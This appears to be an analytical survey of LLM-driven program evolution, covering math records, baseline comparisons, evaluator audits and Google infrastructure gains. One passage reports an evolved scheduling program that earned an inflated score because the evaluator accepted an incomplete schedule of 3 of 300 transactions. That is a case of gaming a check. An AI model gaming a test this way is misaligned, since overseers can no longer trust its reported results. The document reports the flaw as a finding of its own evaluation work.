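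In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve nine lower bounds on Ramsey numbers. Five rose by one, including $R(3,13)$ from 60 to 61. The other four rose by between three and six, including $R(4,20)$ from 234 to 237. Earlier records mostly came from search programs people designed for particular cases, whereas AlphaEvolve wrote the program for each case. The programs did not transfer well from one case to another, and many started from known algebraic graphs.

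The researchers' main contribution was the scoring. Each program returned a valid network and, if possible, a larger one that still contained some forbidden patterns. The score was mainly the size of the valid network, with a large bonus for beating the record. The larger network was worth up to half a point, with more for fewer forbidden patterns, so a program's score could improve before it found a larger valid network.

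The record for $R(4,20)$ lasted only a few months. In August 2026, *Ramsey number R(4,20) ≥ 252* (Yu, 2026) improved it by 15, five times AlphaEvolve's gain. Yu placed 251 points around a circle and linked two points if the distance between them was one of 32 chosen distances. To choose them, Yu used number theory to narrow the 125 possible distances to pools of 50, then searched these pools with simulated annealing, a standard random search. Yu used a language model for literature search, checking and drafting.

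Nagda and colleagues had said it was unclear whether directly prompting a language model could find structures like these. Cremer reported in *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (October 2026) that it could. Each of three separate ChatGPT sessions with GPT-6 Pro raised the lower bound on $R(8,10)$ from 343 to 344 after a one-sentence request. A coding agent, with Cremer suggesting strategies, then raised it to 345 and raised the bound on $R(6,8)$ from 134 to 135. The agent started from published networks, added a point and removed the forbidden patterns this created. AlphaEvolve's developers had not reported results for either number, so the two approaches can't be compared directly, but a general agent now seems able to do this kind of work without an evolutionary archive.

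### From constructions to theorems

A single example proves a lower bound on a Ramsey number, but an upper bound requires a proof that no larger example exists. The best upper bound on $R(8,10)$ is 4,402, more than twelve times Cremer's lower bound.

A construction can still lead to a general theorem if mathematicians have already proved that the theorem follows from it. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used this approach on MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's points into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. Researchers had proved that it is NP-hard to find a division with at least 98.83% as many of these links as the best one, so no efficient method can guarantee this unless P = NP. The proof depended on a gadget, a small network that translates part of a known hard problem into MAX-4-CUT.

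AlphaEvolve found a better gadget with 19 points, in which some links have up to 1,429 times the weight of others. This gadget lowered the threshold to 98.7%, and the existing proof extended the result to all networks. AlphaEvolve also made checking gadgets 10,000 times faster, which let the search explore larger ones. The researchers verified the final gadget with the original, slower check, so an error in the evolved checker could not affect the theorem.

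Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, also used an existing theorem, in this case to lower the upper bound on $\omega$, the exponent that describes how the number of operations grows with matrix size under the best possible method. Under the theorem, any numbers that satisfy a certain set of constraints give a valid upper bound. The researchers reformulated the problem to handle about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000, and designed a new optimizer, which AlphaEvolve then refined. This lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177, with about 60% of the improvement coming before AlphaEvolve was involved.

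Constructions can also help people find a proof. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had helped Tao and other mathematicians solve problems posed by Erdős, though they did not name the problems. Tao describes using such tools to look for counterexamples to an inequality and to examine its extreme cases, which makes a rigorous proof easier to find.

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Proving it required a different kind of work, because one zero off the line would have disproved it but no number of zeros on the line could prove it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).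 In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". This account describes a collaboration and gives no reason to credit the result to program evolution.

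## How much the search adds to the language model

When program evolution sets a record, the credit could belong to the language model, the search around it, or the people who set up the problem. One way to find out is to remove a part of the system and see how much worse it does.

### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues did this on two tasks. One was the search for matrix-multiplication schemes. The other was the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. On the matrix task they tested five reduced versions of AlphaEvolve:

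- no evolution: the model received the same initial program every time
- no full-file evolution: the model could change only the loss function
- no context: the prompt left out background on the problem
- no prompt evolution: the model could not add instructions of its own
- one small model in place of the usual mixture

On the kissing number they tested only the versions without evolution and without context. Each version ran three times with different random seeds.

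The published curves plot a score, averaged over many targets, against the share of the computing budget spent. The full system beat every reduced version on both tasks, which is good evidence that AlphaEvolve needed its archive for them. The size of the effect is harder to judge because this average doesn't translate into multiplications saved.

The version without evolution was also a weak baseline. Its programs were never more than one edit away from a crude starting program, whereas the program behind the 48-multiplication scheme had accumulated 15 mutations. A stronger baseline would sample many complete solutions from the model, or repeatedly edit the best program so far. The white paper reports neither comparison.

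### Two baselines without selection

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two methods that each fit in a single Python file. Independent sampling gives the model the same task description every time, asks for a whole program, and keeps the best one. Sequential conditioned sampling works in generations of 20 programs. From the second generation on, each prompt also includes three programs from the previous generation with their scores. The method picks these at random from the programs that ran, regardless of score. After ten generations it starts again from scratch.

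Each method had a budget of $20 for model calls on each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. All three used Gemini 2.5 models and the same plain prompt. The table shows five of the problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
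| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and tied with it on two. Sequential sampling beat it on four and tied on two. Neither baseline is therefore clearly better than ShinkaEvolve, but ShinkaEvolve's parent selection, islands and filter for near-copies gave it no clear advantage either. The comparison is unlikely to be biased against ShinkaEvolve, because Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, which built ShinkaEvolve, and Lange, its lead developer, helped with the runs.

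The baselines did even better on programming-contest problems, where both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten with a limit of 50 programs per problem. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten such competitions, but independent sampling beat it on only two. First attempts at these competitions almost always produced errors when run, so Gideoni and colleagues had to give both baselines a debugging step.

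### Hints, formulations and lucky scores

ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing contains expert advice, such as placing circles at the corners and using SciPy's optimizers. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known score in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a plain prompt. If the prompt made no difference, a gap this large in favor of the expert advice would occur about one time in five, so the test is only suggestive.

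The same advice lowered the baselines' scores, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to prevent the particular mistakes ShinkaEvolve makes. In an earlier version of the study, though, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing when it was given a function that computes the largest possible radii for given centres.

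Changing the formulation of a problem had a larger effect than changing the search. The uncertainty inequality concerns how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative for good. AlphaEvolve's version of the problem considers only functions of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{n=0}^{N} \alpha_n\, H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x)\, e^{-\pi x^2}$$

with $N = 3$, where the $H_{4n}$ are standard polynomials called Hermite polynomials and the search chooses the coefficients $\alpha_n$. Only three numbers are free, so it isn't surprising that every method found the same best value, 0.3521, against an earlier 0.3523. Gideoni and colleagues then raised $N$ to 7 and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The new formulation lowered the bound about 20 times as much as the search had within the old one.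 It still fell short of the 0.3216 that AlphaEvolve later reached with another formulation.

Restricting a search space has the opposite effect. On Erdős's overlap problem, where lower scores are better, the methods can normally build a step function with any number of steps, and they get close to 0.381. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed only ten steps, all three methods got no lower than 0.3824.

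In a third experiment, Gideoni and colleagues compared the scaffolds that ShinkaEvolve had evolved for AIME mathematics problems with ones designed by independent sampling and by ADAS, an earlier system for designing agents. Each search scored its scaffolds three times on the 30 questions of the 2024 contest, and the researchers then tested the winners on the 2025 contest. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for all three methods, but by only about five for majority voting, a hand-designed scaffold that runs the model on the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Majority voting also scored higher than all three on the 2025 questions.

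The 2025 contest was probably harder, which would explain part of the drop. The rest looks like a result of selecting lucky scores, as described earlier. When Gideoni and colleagues tested each winner ten times, a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a run of the scaffold from independent sampling, so neither was clearly better. Re-testing the most promising fifth of the sampled scaffolds before picking a winner produced a scaffold that did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

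### How far the baseline results reach

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem, because running all three methods on one problem cost more than $70. Single runs are a poor guide to how well a search system performs, as Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution or Illusion?* when they ran three systems 40 times on each of five tasks. On the 26-circle problem, OpenEvolve's average run reached 2.547 and its best reached 2.623. On a task about the cost of cloud data transfers, EvoX ranked last of the three on average but first when each system was judged by its best of 40 runs. A second ShinkaEvolve run could therefore have changed several of the nine results, in either direction.

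The budget was also small, probably far below AlphaEvolve's, though it was more than the roughly $12 that Lange and colleagues spent on ShinkaEvolve's own circle-packing run. A search on such a budget can miss much better solutions. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 spheres and both baselines reached 438, far below even the previous record of 592, which AlphaEvolve beat by one. When all the methods fall this far short, a tie between them doesn't show which would win with enough resources.

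AlphaEvolve's reuse of earlier constructions may explain part of the gap. On many of its mathematical problems, each new program started from the best construction found so far. Early programs made large gains from simple starts, and later ones specialized in fine adjustments. In the $20 experiments, every program had to build its answer within five minutes, and the baselines kept no constructions from one program to the next, although sequential sampling did pass on code. AlphaEvolve's own ablation also supports this explanation, since removing evolution worsened its results on this problem.

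### What changes during a run

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines the search process instead of comparing final scores. Its dataset, EvoTrace, records 121 runs of OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve with five language models, on six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and together the runs produced more than 10,000 programs. A companion tool, EvoReplay, can return to any point in a run and try something different.

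A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types. The most common type was changing numerical settings. The edits most likely to raise the score were of other types:

| Type of edit | Odds of raising the score, relative to other edits | Number of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing an outside library | 3.58 | 104 |
| Making the same computation faster | 1.61 | 464 |
| Replacing a core part of the algorithm | 1.55 | 1,075 |

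Pelleriti and colleagues report that the model's labels for this type failed a check against a human's, so the figure for libraries is uncertain. Numerical changes were 27% more common among the ancestors of the final best programs than among edits in general, which suggests that they were useful.

The winning program was usually a few edits away from the starting program, with a median of six on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. Most of the hundred or so programs in a run were on branches that did not lead to the winner, though some may have served as examples in the prompts that produced its ancestors.

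Searches also repeated themselves. About 30% of the lines that edits added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before. In one run, a setting called the cooling rate changed from 0.99992 to 0.99988, returned to 0.99992 a few rounds later, and then changed and returned again. The share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the restored lines as exact copies, but their appendix indicates that the 30% also includes changes to comments and lines that differ from the deleted ones only in their numbers. Some restoring is sensible because it undoes changes that didn't work, but a search with no access to its rejected changes is likely to repeat them.

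To test whether breakthroughs were repeatable, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and sent the prompt from each one to a model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran but almost never matched the original. Their median score was 76% of the original's, which the researchers take to mean that much of the gain is reproducible. The figure doesn't show that, because it compares total scores rather than improvements over the parent program. If a breakthrough raised a circle packing score from 2.54 to 2.63, a replay that improved nothing would still get 97% of the breakthrough's score.

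### Tuning and overfitting

EvoReplay also tested how much of a run's later progress came from adjusting numbers. A language model identified the tunable constants, usually about six, in a program taken from the middle of a run. Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses the results so far to choose which settings to try next, then had 24 evaluations to improve those constants.

This tuning raised the score of 22 of the 36 programs. Pelleriti and colleagues compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final best of the run they came from, and 13 matched or beat it. In one Heilbronn run, 100 rounds of evolution had reached a score of 0.521, and tuning a program from the middle of that run gave 0.886. These comparisons come from the mathematical tasks, and evolution had found each program's structure before the tuning began. The results suggest stopping evolution earlier and tuning the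 numbers with a cheaper method, much as X-evolve does throughout its search.

Each contest problem has a private set of tests that the search doesn't use, so overfitting can be measured. Pelleriti and colleagues used these tests to rescore 30 results whose public scores had risen during the search. Nine had improved, nine had got worse, and twelve had not changed, so a public score that rose through selection was a poor guide to whether the program had become better at the task. Six of the nine declines were at most 69 points on the contest's rating scale, but the other three ranged from 489 to 1,995. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610.

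### A record from the first version

In August 2026, a coding agent built on Claude packed 27 circles into a unit square with radii that sum to 2.685979, beating the record of 2.685350 that had stood since 2011. Packomania, the website that keeps these records, accepted the new packing. *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026), by the technology services company Cognizant, describes how the agent repeatedly rewrote its own solver, tested it and saved the result. The agent arrived at the decisive idea, which was to search only over the positions of the centres and compute the best radii exactly. ExpEvolve's designers had built this shortcut into their version of the 26-circle problem by hand.

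The solver starts from random layouts, so a single run is weak evidence of how good it is. Cognizant therefore ran every saved version 50 times. The first version, which cost $2.48 to produce, already found the record packing in 10% of runs. About $12 of further self-improvement raised this to 14%.

Cognizant concludes that the ability came from the model and that the loop made it more reliable. The first claim is well supported, but the second is doubtful because 10% and 14% of 50 attempts are five and seven successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Running the first version 22 times would have given about a 90% chance of finding the record, with no further model calls. The packing came from the most exploratory of six parallel loops, the one that could also rewrite its own improvement process. If the first version could already find the record, that freedom probably had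 little to do with the result.

A month later, Sander (2026) set ten records for packing between 101 and 114 circles in a similar project, *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*. The project used one script and one model, kept only the best solver, and cost $27.72. The simple starting solver beat all ten old records before the loop changed it, and accounted for about three-quarters of the total improvement. The first $4.96 of model calls then raised the combined score by 0.57, and the remaining $22.76 raised it by 0.02.

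The old records were also easy to beat. The record for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101, so anyone could have beaten it by adding a tiny circle to the 101-circle packing. Finding a benchmark that few people had worked on contributed more to these results than evolution did.

### When accumulated search pays

Simple methods do well on circle packing because a capable model can already propose the right approach, which is to run a numerical optimizer from many starting points. Other tasks benefit from a longer search. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on five tasks, again with 40 runs of each. It compared each system with independent sampling that used the same number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A program from an evolutionary search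 used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, mainly because its prompt includes earlier programs. Studies that give both methods the same number of programs therefore give evolution far more computing.

At equal cost, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than sampling's on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, the Heilbronn triangle problem, it was 23% to 28% higher. One system seemed to be five times as good as sampling at scheduling database transactions, until an audit found that its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions and the evaluator had accepted the incomplete schedule. With such programs removed, the advantage was 2%.

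A margin of a few per cent can still matter. On circle packing, EvoX and AdaEvolve led sampling by 4%, and the record of 2.636 is only 3.7% above the hand-made grid. Correcting for cost lowered evolution's average lead only from 9% to 7%. Evolution was still improving at the largest budget tested, while sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks, so a longer test would probably have favoured evolution.

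How much the search adds depends on the model as well as the task, so a task may need accumulated search with one model and hardly any with another. Evolution's lead on the cloud-transfer task was almost nothing with GPT-5 mini but between 53% and 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the study by Gideoni and colleagues, independent sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro got within 0.2% of the circle-packing record.

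Building on earlier revisions helps most clearly when a task depends on facts that only feedback can supply. In *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a model improves a prompt or a short program after seeing a few of its failures. One task required a prompt for sorting bank customers' questions into 12 categories whose names appeared only in the feedback, which showed four failures at a time. When every revision started from the original prompt, the model kept seeing the same four failures, so it learned only four names and sorted 32% of new questions correctly. When each revision started from the best prompt so far, new failures replaced the solved ones in the feedback, and accuracy reached 86%.

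Across the study's seven main tasks, building on the best version raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points. Starting over still did worse when the model was shown a summary of every failure in each round. Yang and Shi chose most of these tasks so that the model had to learn the rules from feedback, and they acknowledge that this favours building on earlier versions. A search over real software may resemble these tasks if the model has to discover how an unfamiliar system behaves.

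A search can accumulate improvements without an archive. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) kept only the best program and had a model write up to 512 edits of it per round. With a small open model, this method matched the best published circle packing to eight digits within 14 rounds. It also beat AlphaEvolve's bound on Erdős's overlap problem. Given the same number of model calls, it did better on circle packing than repeatedly editing the original program, but the two methods did not differ significantly on a third problem, about sums and differences of sets.

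This seems to conflict with ShinkaEvolve's tests, where always choosing the best program as the parent led to a plateau. The number of attempts may explain the difference. ShinkaEvolve was designed for a few hundred samples, while a search that can try 512 edits of one program has a good chance of finding a rare large improvement without going through weaker programs first. Beck and colleagues were not trying to save samples, so their result doesn't show that an archive is useless when the number of tests is limited.

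The experiments suggest that accumulated search helps most when no single answer from the model could contain the solution. Such a solution may need many changes that build on one another, as with matrix multiplication, or facts that only testing can reveal. Repeated sampling does nearly as well when the model can write a good method in one attempt. If the method is right but its settings are poor, tuning them with a conventional optimizer takes less compute. When very different searches all stop at the same value, as they did on the uncertainty inequality, the problem's formulation is the first thing to change.

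These cases are difficult to tell apart in advance. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which searched for programs that manage mobile networks, evolution kept improving over 64 proposals, while prompting alone gained little after its first few. That test counted proposals rather than tokens, so it probably overstates evolution's advantage. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compared 30 search designs on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. No design was reliably best, and variants of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler designs. But early progress predicted the final result. Starting several designs at once, dropping the weak ones and giving their budget to the rest worked better than picking one design at random.

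## Evolving the code and hardware that AI runs on

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to four parts of the infrastructure Google uses to train and run its models. Small improvements matter more here than in circle packing, where beating the record by 0.01% has no practical use. Even a 1% saving is worth a lot of money when a program runs all day in every Google data centre.

### Four parts of Google's infrastructure

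The result closest to self-improvement concerns a kernel, a low-level program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, the model that AlphaEvolve uses. Large matrices don't fit in a chip's fast memory, so the kernel splits them into tiles and multiplies them tile by tile. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and the compiler. Engineers can search for the best size again whenever a shape changes, or write a rule that picks a size for any shape.

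AlphaEvolve evolved that rule. The evaluator timed each version on real TPUs, Google's AI chips, using half of a set of shapes collected from the kernel's users and keeping the other half as a test. The evolved rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The search took days instead of the months engineers would have needed. It couldn't introduce mathematical errors, because the rule only affects how the work is divided.

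Data-centre scheduling allowed a similar safeguard. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns each incoming job to a machine. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors are half idle, the idle half is stranded. AlphaEvolve evolved the function that ranks the available machines. For a job that would take a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processing capacity and a fraction $m$ of its free memory, the winning function gives the machine a score of

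$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when $c$ and $m$ are equal, so the function gives higher scores to machines whose spare resources match the job's proportions. If a job would use 20% of a machine's spare processing capacity and 20% of its spare memory, the machine scores −2.4. If the job would use 10% of the processing capacity and 40% of the memory, the score is −4.75. Borg has already checked that every machine on the list can run the job, so a poor ranking can waste resources but can't produce an invalid assignment. The function did well in a simulator, including on recent workloads that the search had not used. Google then deployed it everywhere, and measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

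AlphaEvolve also edited the description of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU to remove some unnecessary bits. The chip's designers checked that the circuit still worked. However, software used later in the design process independently made the same improvement, so AlphaEvolve's edit probably made little difference to the finished chip. It did show that the method can work on hardware designs.

The fourth task was to speed up attention, the central computation in most language models, for a heavily used model running on GPUs. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimized. It made the attention kernel 32% faster and the steps before and after it 15% faster. Edits to this code could easily change its output, so the evaluator compared every version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

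Random tests alone can miss rare errors, which matters most in security software. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) sped up programs that compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. For one of the two encryption schemes, their tests encrypted random inputs, ran the new code, decrypted the output and compared it with the expected answer. A programmer still reviews the winning program before it enters the library, because automatically checking that two such programs are equivalent is an unsolved research problem.

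### Why a 23% gain became 1%

Amdahl's law describes how much a whole process gains when one part of it gets faster. If that part takes a fraction $p$ of the original time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Novikov and colleagues don't report the share of Gemini's training time that the kernel took, $p$, but we can estimate it from their figures. With $s = 1.23$, the kernel needs about 18.7% less time. For this to save 1% of the total, $p$ must be about 0.01 / 0.187, or 5.3%. If "23% faster" instead means that the kernel takes 23% less time, $p$ is 4.3%. The kernel therefore took roughly 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

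In the encryption project, AlphaEvolve improved a step that took 9.4 of the 10 milliseconds needed for an operation called bootstrapping. It cut the step to 3.5 milliseconds, making the step about 2.7 times as fast and the whole operation 2.5 times as fast. The search took 24 hours on 100 TPU chips. Gorantala and colleagues warn that faster kernels often fail to speed up a complete program, because moving data between chips takes time too. They recommend evolving several kernels together and scoring them by the time the whole module takes.

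Large gains in training speed would need many improvements like the one to Gemini's kernel. After $n$ successive cuts of 1%, training takes $0.99^n$ of its original time, which reaches one half when $n = \ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99$, or about 69. Nearly all of those cuts would have to come from other parts of the process, since this kernel now takes only about 4% of the original training time. A later section discusses whether each saving would make the next one easier to find.

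### Uses reported in May 2026

A year after the white paper, a post by Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. The post also lists results from other companies, including the speed-up at Klarna mentioned earlier.

| Use | Reported gain | Whose result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for what to keep in a cache | Two days of work instead of months | Google |
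| Spanner, a database | 20% less data written to storage per request | Google |
| Compiler strategies | Software takes nearly 9% less storage | Google |
| Schrödinger, models of forces between atoms | About 4 times as fast in training and use | Customer |
| Substrate, simulation of chip manufacturing | "Multi-fold" speed-up | Customer |
| FM Logistic, delivery routes | 10.4% more efficient | Customer |
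| WPP, models of advertising campaigns | 10% more accurate | Customer |

The post gives few details about the baselines, so the table is better evidence of how widely people use AlphaEvolve than of how much it adds. The customers' largest speed-ups may be so large partly because experts had worked less on that software than on Google's most important kernels. The 20% reduction in the data Spanner writes also doesn't mean the database is 20% cheaper to run.

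### The Berkeley studies

Researchers without access to Google's systems can do similar work with open-source tools. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, used OpenEvolve on 11 computer systems research problems. Their best-known result concerns mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few for each piece of text.

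Some experts are used more than others, and the GPUs that hold them become overloaded. The software that runs the model therefore copies the most-used experts and redistributes them across the GPUs whenever demand shifts. It should do this quickly and spread the load evenly.

A good method is to sort the experts by load and deal them out to the GPUs in a zigzag. Suppose six experts with loads of 9, 8, 7, 3, 2 and 1 are split across three GPUs. Dealing in the same order twice gives the GPUs loads of 12, 10 and 8. Reversing the order on the second pass gives each a load of 10.

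The search started from a public program by the AI company DeepSeek, which took 540 milliseconds to redistribute the experts. A private program from an unnamed leading AI lab already used the zigzag and took 19.6 milliseconds. OpenEvolve's program took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load as well as the other two did. The search also found the zigzag, though the model probably hadn't seen the private program in training. It took about five hours and cost less than $10, not counting the researchers' time to set up the problem.

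Cheng and colleagues describe this as a fivefold speed-up over the lab's program, though their summary table lists only a twofold speed-up. The search scored programs in a 168-line simulator, not in a working AI service. Even if the fivefold speed-up holds in practice, it saves 16 milliseconds per redistribution. By Amdahl's law, the benefit depends on the fraction of its time the service spends redistributing experts.

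The other ten problems had mixed results. One program placed models on GPUs at 18.5% lower cost than a published method. For scheduling database transactions, the search only rediscovered the best published algorithm, which the model had probably seen in training. When the researchers relaxed the problem's constraints, the search found a new algorithm whose schedules took 34% less time. An attempt to compress a model's weights produced a clearly worse model. Different students ran these searches with different settings, so the first study couldn't show how reliable the method was.

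In a follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve three times each on ten problems, with two models and 100 rounds per run. They report an expert-placement program 13 times as fast as the private program, but no improvement over the best human method for transferring data between clouds.

One of the first study's gains also looks less dependable. The task was to run jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any moment, without missing a deadline. In the first study, OpenEvolve beat the best published method by an average of 7% in cost savings after 400 rounds. In the follow-up, where lower scores are better, the published method scored 101.7. OpenEvolve did worse, averaging 112.7 with GPT-5 and 107.4 with Gemini 3 Pro, while GEPA did better, averaging 99.1 and 95.7 with the same models. OpenEvolve's earlier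 success may have depended on the longer search or on a lucky run.

Amdahl's law also applies to research projects. In a survey of 31 PhD students by Cheng and colleagues, designing algorithms took 21.5% of their time and evaluating them 20.1%. If program evolution eliminated both, a project would finish about 1.7 times as fast. The students would still have to choose the problem, build the evaluator and write the paper.

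### Agents that edit a training script

A loop can also edit the code that defines and trains a model. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training script of a small language model. Each version trains for five minutes on one GPU. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, called bits per byte (lower is better). The agent keeps a change only if it beats the best score so far, so autoresearch has no archive of weaker versions to use as parents.

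*GEAR* (Jeddi, Le and colleagues, 2026) keeps a small population of scripts, with places reserved for the best one, one that uses little memory and one that takes a different approach. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 either edits one script or moves an idea from one script to another. The system has three variants, which control the search with a prompt that describes the rules, a fixed program that enforces them, or a program that the agent may rewrite.

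Over 100 experiments, plain autoresearch reached 0.9823 and stopped improving halfway through. The three GEAR variants reached 0.9800, 0.9791 and 0.9766, and all were still improving in the last quarter. The variant with editable rules did best. The agent edited the rules six times, each time because they had produced a pointless suggestion, such as merging a script with its own parent.

An early experiment in that run shows how an archive can help. The agent made the model deeper, which worsened the score because it made too little progress in five minutes. The search kept the deeper script in its archive anyway. The agent then found in other experiments that halving the batch size, the amount of text processed between weight updates, worked better. At experiment 37, it returned to the deeper model with the smaller batch, and this time the extra depth improved the score. Three experiments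 later, the run passed autoresearch's final score.

The final scores are weaker evidence, because Jeddi and colleagues compare only one run of each design. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran a similar code-editing agent three times with each of several models. With Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation between runs was 0.0027. Two of GEAR's three leads over autoresearch are about that size, and the largest is 0.0057. GEAR may well be better, but single runs aren't enough to establish by how much or to rank its variants.

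### Agents compared with ordinary tuning

Many of the changes an agent makes to a training script are to numerical settings, such as learning rates, batch sizes, and the number of layers. These settings are called hyperparameters, and researchers had automatic methods for choosing them long before language models. Ferreira and colleagues extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's script and gave each method 24 hours of training time, with three runs per method. The starting script scored about 0.991.

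| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 | The whole script | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent, with Qwen3.5 27B | The whole script | 0.9814 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent, with Qwen3.5 27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

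TPE and CMA-ES are conventional methods that use past results to decide which settings to try next. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even the best code-editing agent does worse than the best conventional method. But Opus 4.6 and TPE differ by only 0.0002, far less than the variation between runs, so it is fairer to call them tied. The budget left out the language models' response time, which favoured the agents, but people had chosen sensible ranges for the 14 settings, which favoured the conventional methods. Stronger models released since then might do better at rewriting the whole script.

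The agent that could change only the 14 settings did worse than random search. It settled early on a narrow range of values and rarely tried others. In two other methods based on language models, about half or more of the trials ran out of memory, even though the models were shown which earlier trials had failed. The rate was roughly the same for random search but only 11% for TPE.

Centaur, which had the best result, combines the two approaches. CMA-ES runs the search, but in 30% of trials a language model receives CMA-ES's proposal and current estimates and may override the proposal. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and chose a type of attention that needs less memory. The resulting script reached a new best score for that run. Giving the model more control could hurt results, as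 when the score worsened to 0.9902 with Qwen3.5 27B making 80% of the choices.

### From small training runs to large ones

These loops train tiny models because they need many tests. A hundred five-minute runs take a little over eight hours on one GPU, while a hundred month-long runs would take more than eight years if done one after another. A small training run is only a proxy for a large one, whereas the evaluator could time Gemini's kernel on the chips and matrix shapes used in practice.

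Short training runs can favour changes that may not help in longer ones. GEAR's smaller batch lets the model make more updates in five minutes, but this advantage may shrink or disappear when training lasts for weeks. All of GEAR's published comparisons use the five-minute limit, so they don't show whether the advantage lasts. Short runs also favour methods that improve quickly at first, whether or not they end up ahead.

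The most direct evidence on scale comes from the search for new optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. In *OPTScientist*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) had language models write optimizers in a small special-purpose programming language. A compiler rejected invalid optimizers before training, and promising ones advanced through tests on progressively larger models. Because small tests can favour optimizers that are fragile or need a lot of memory, the final choice also had to do well in longer training.

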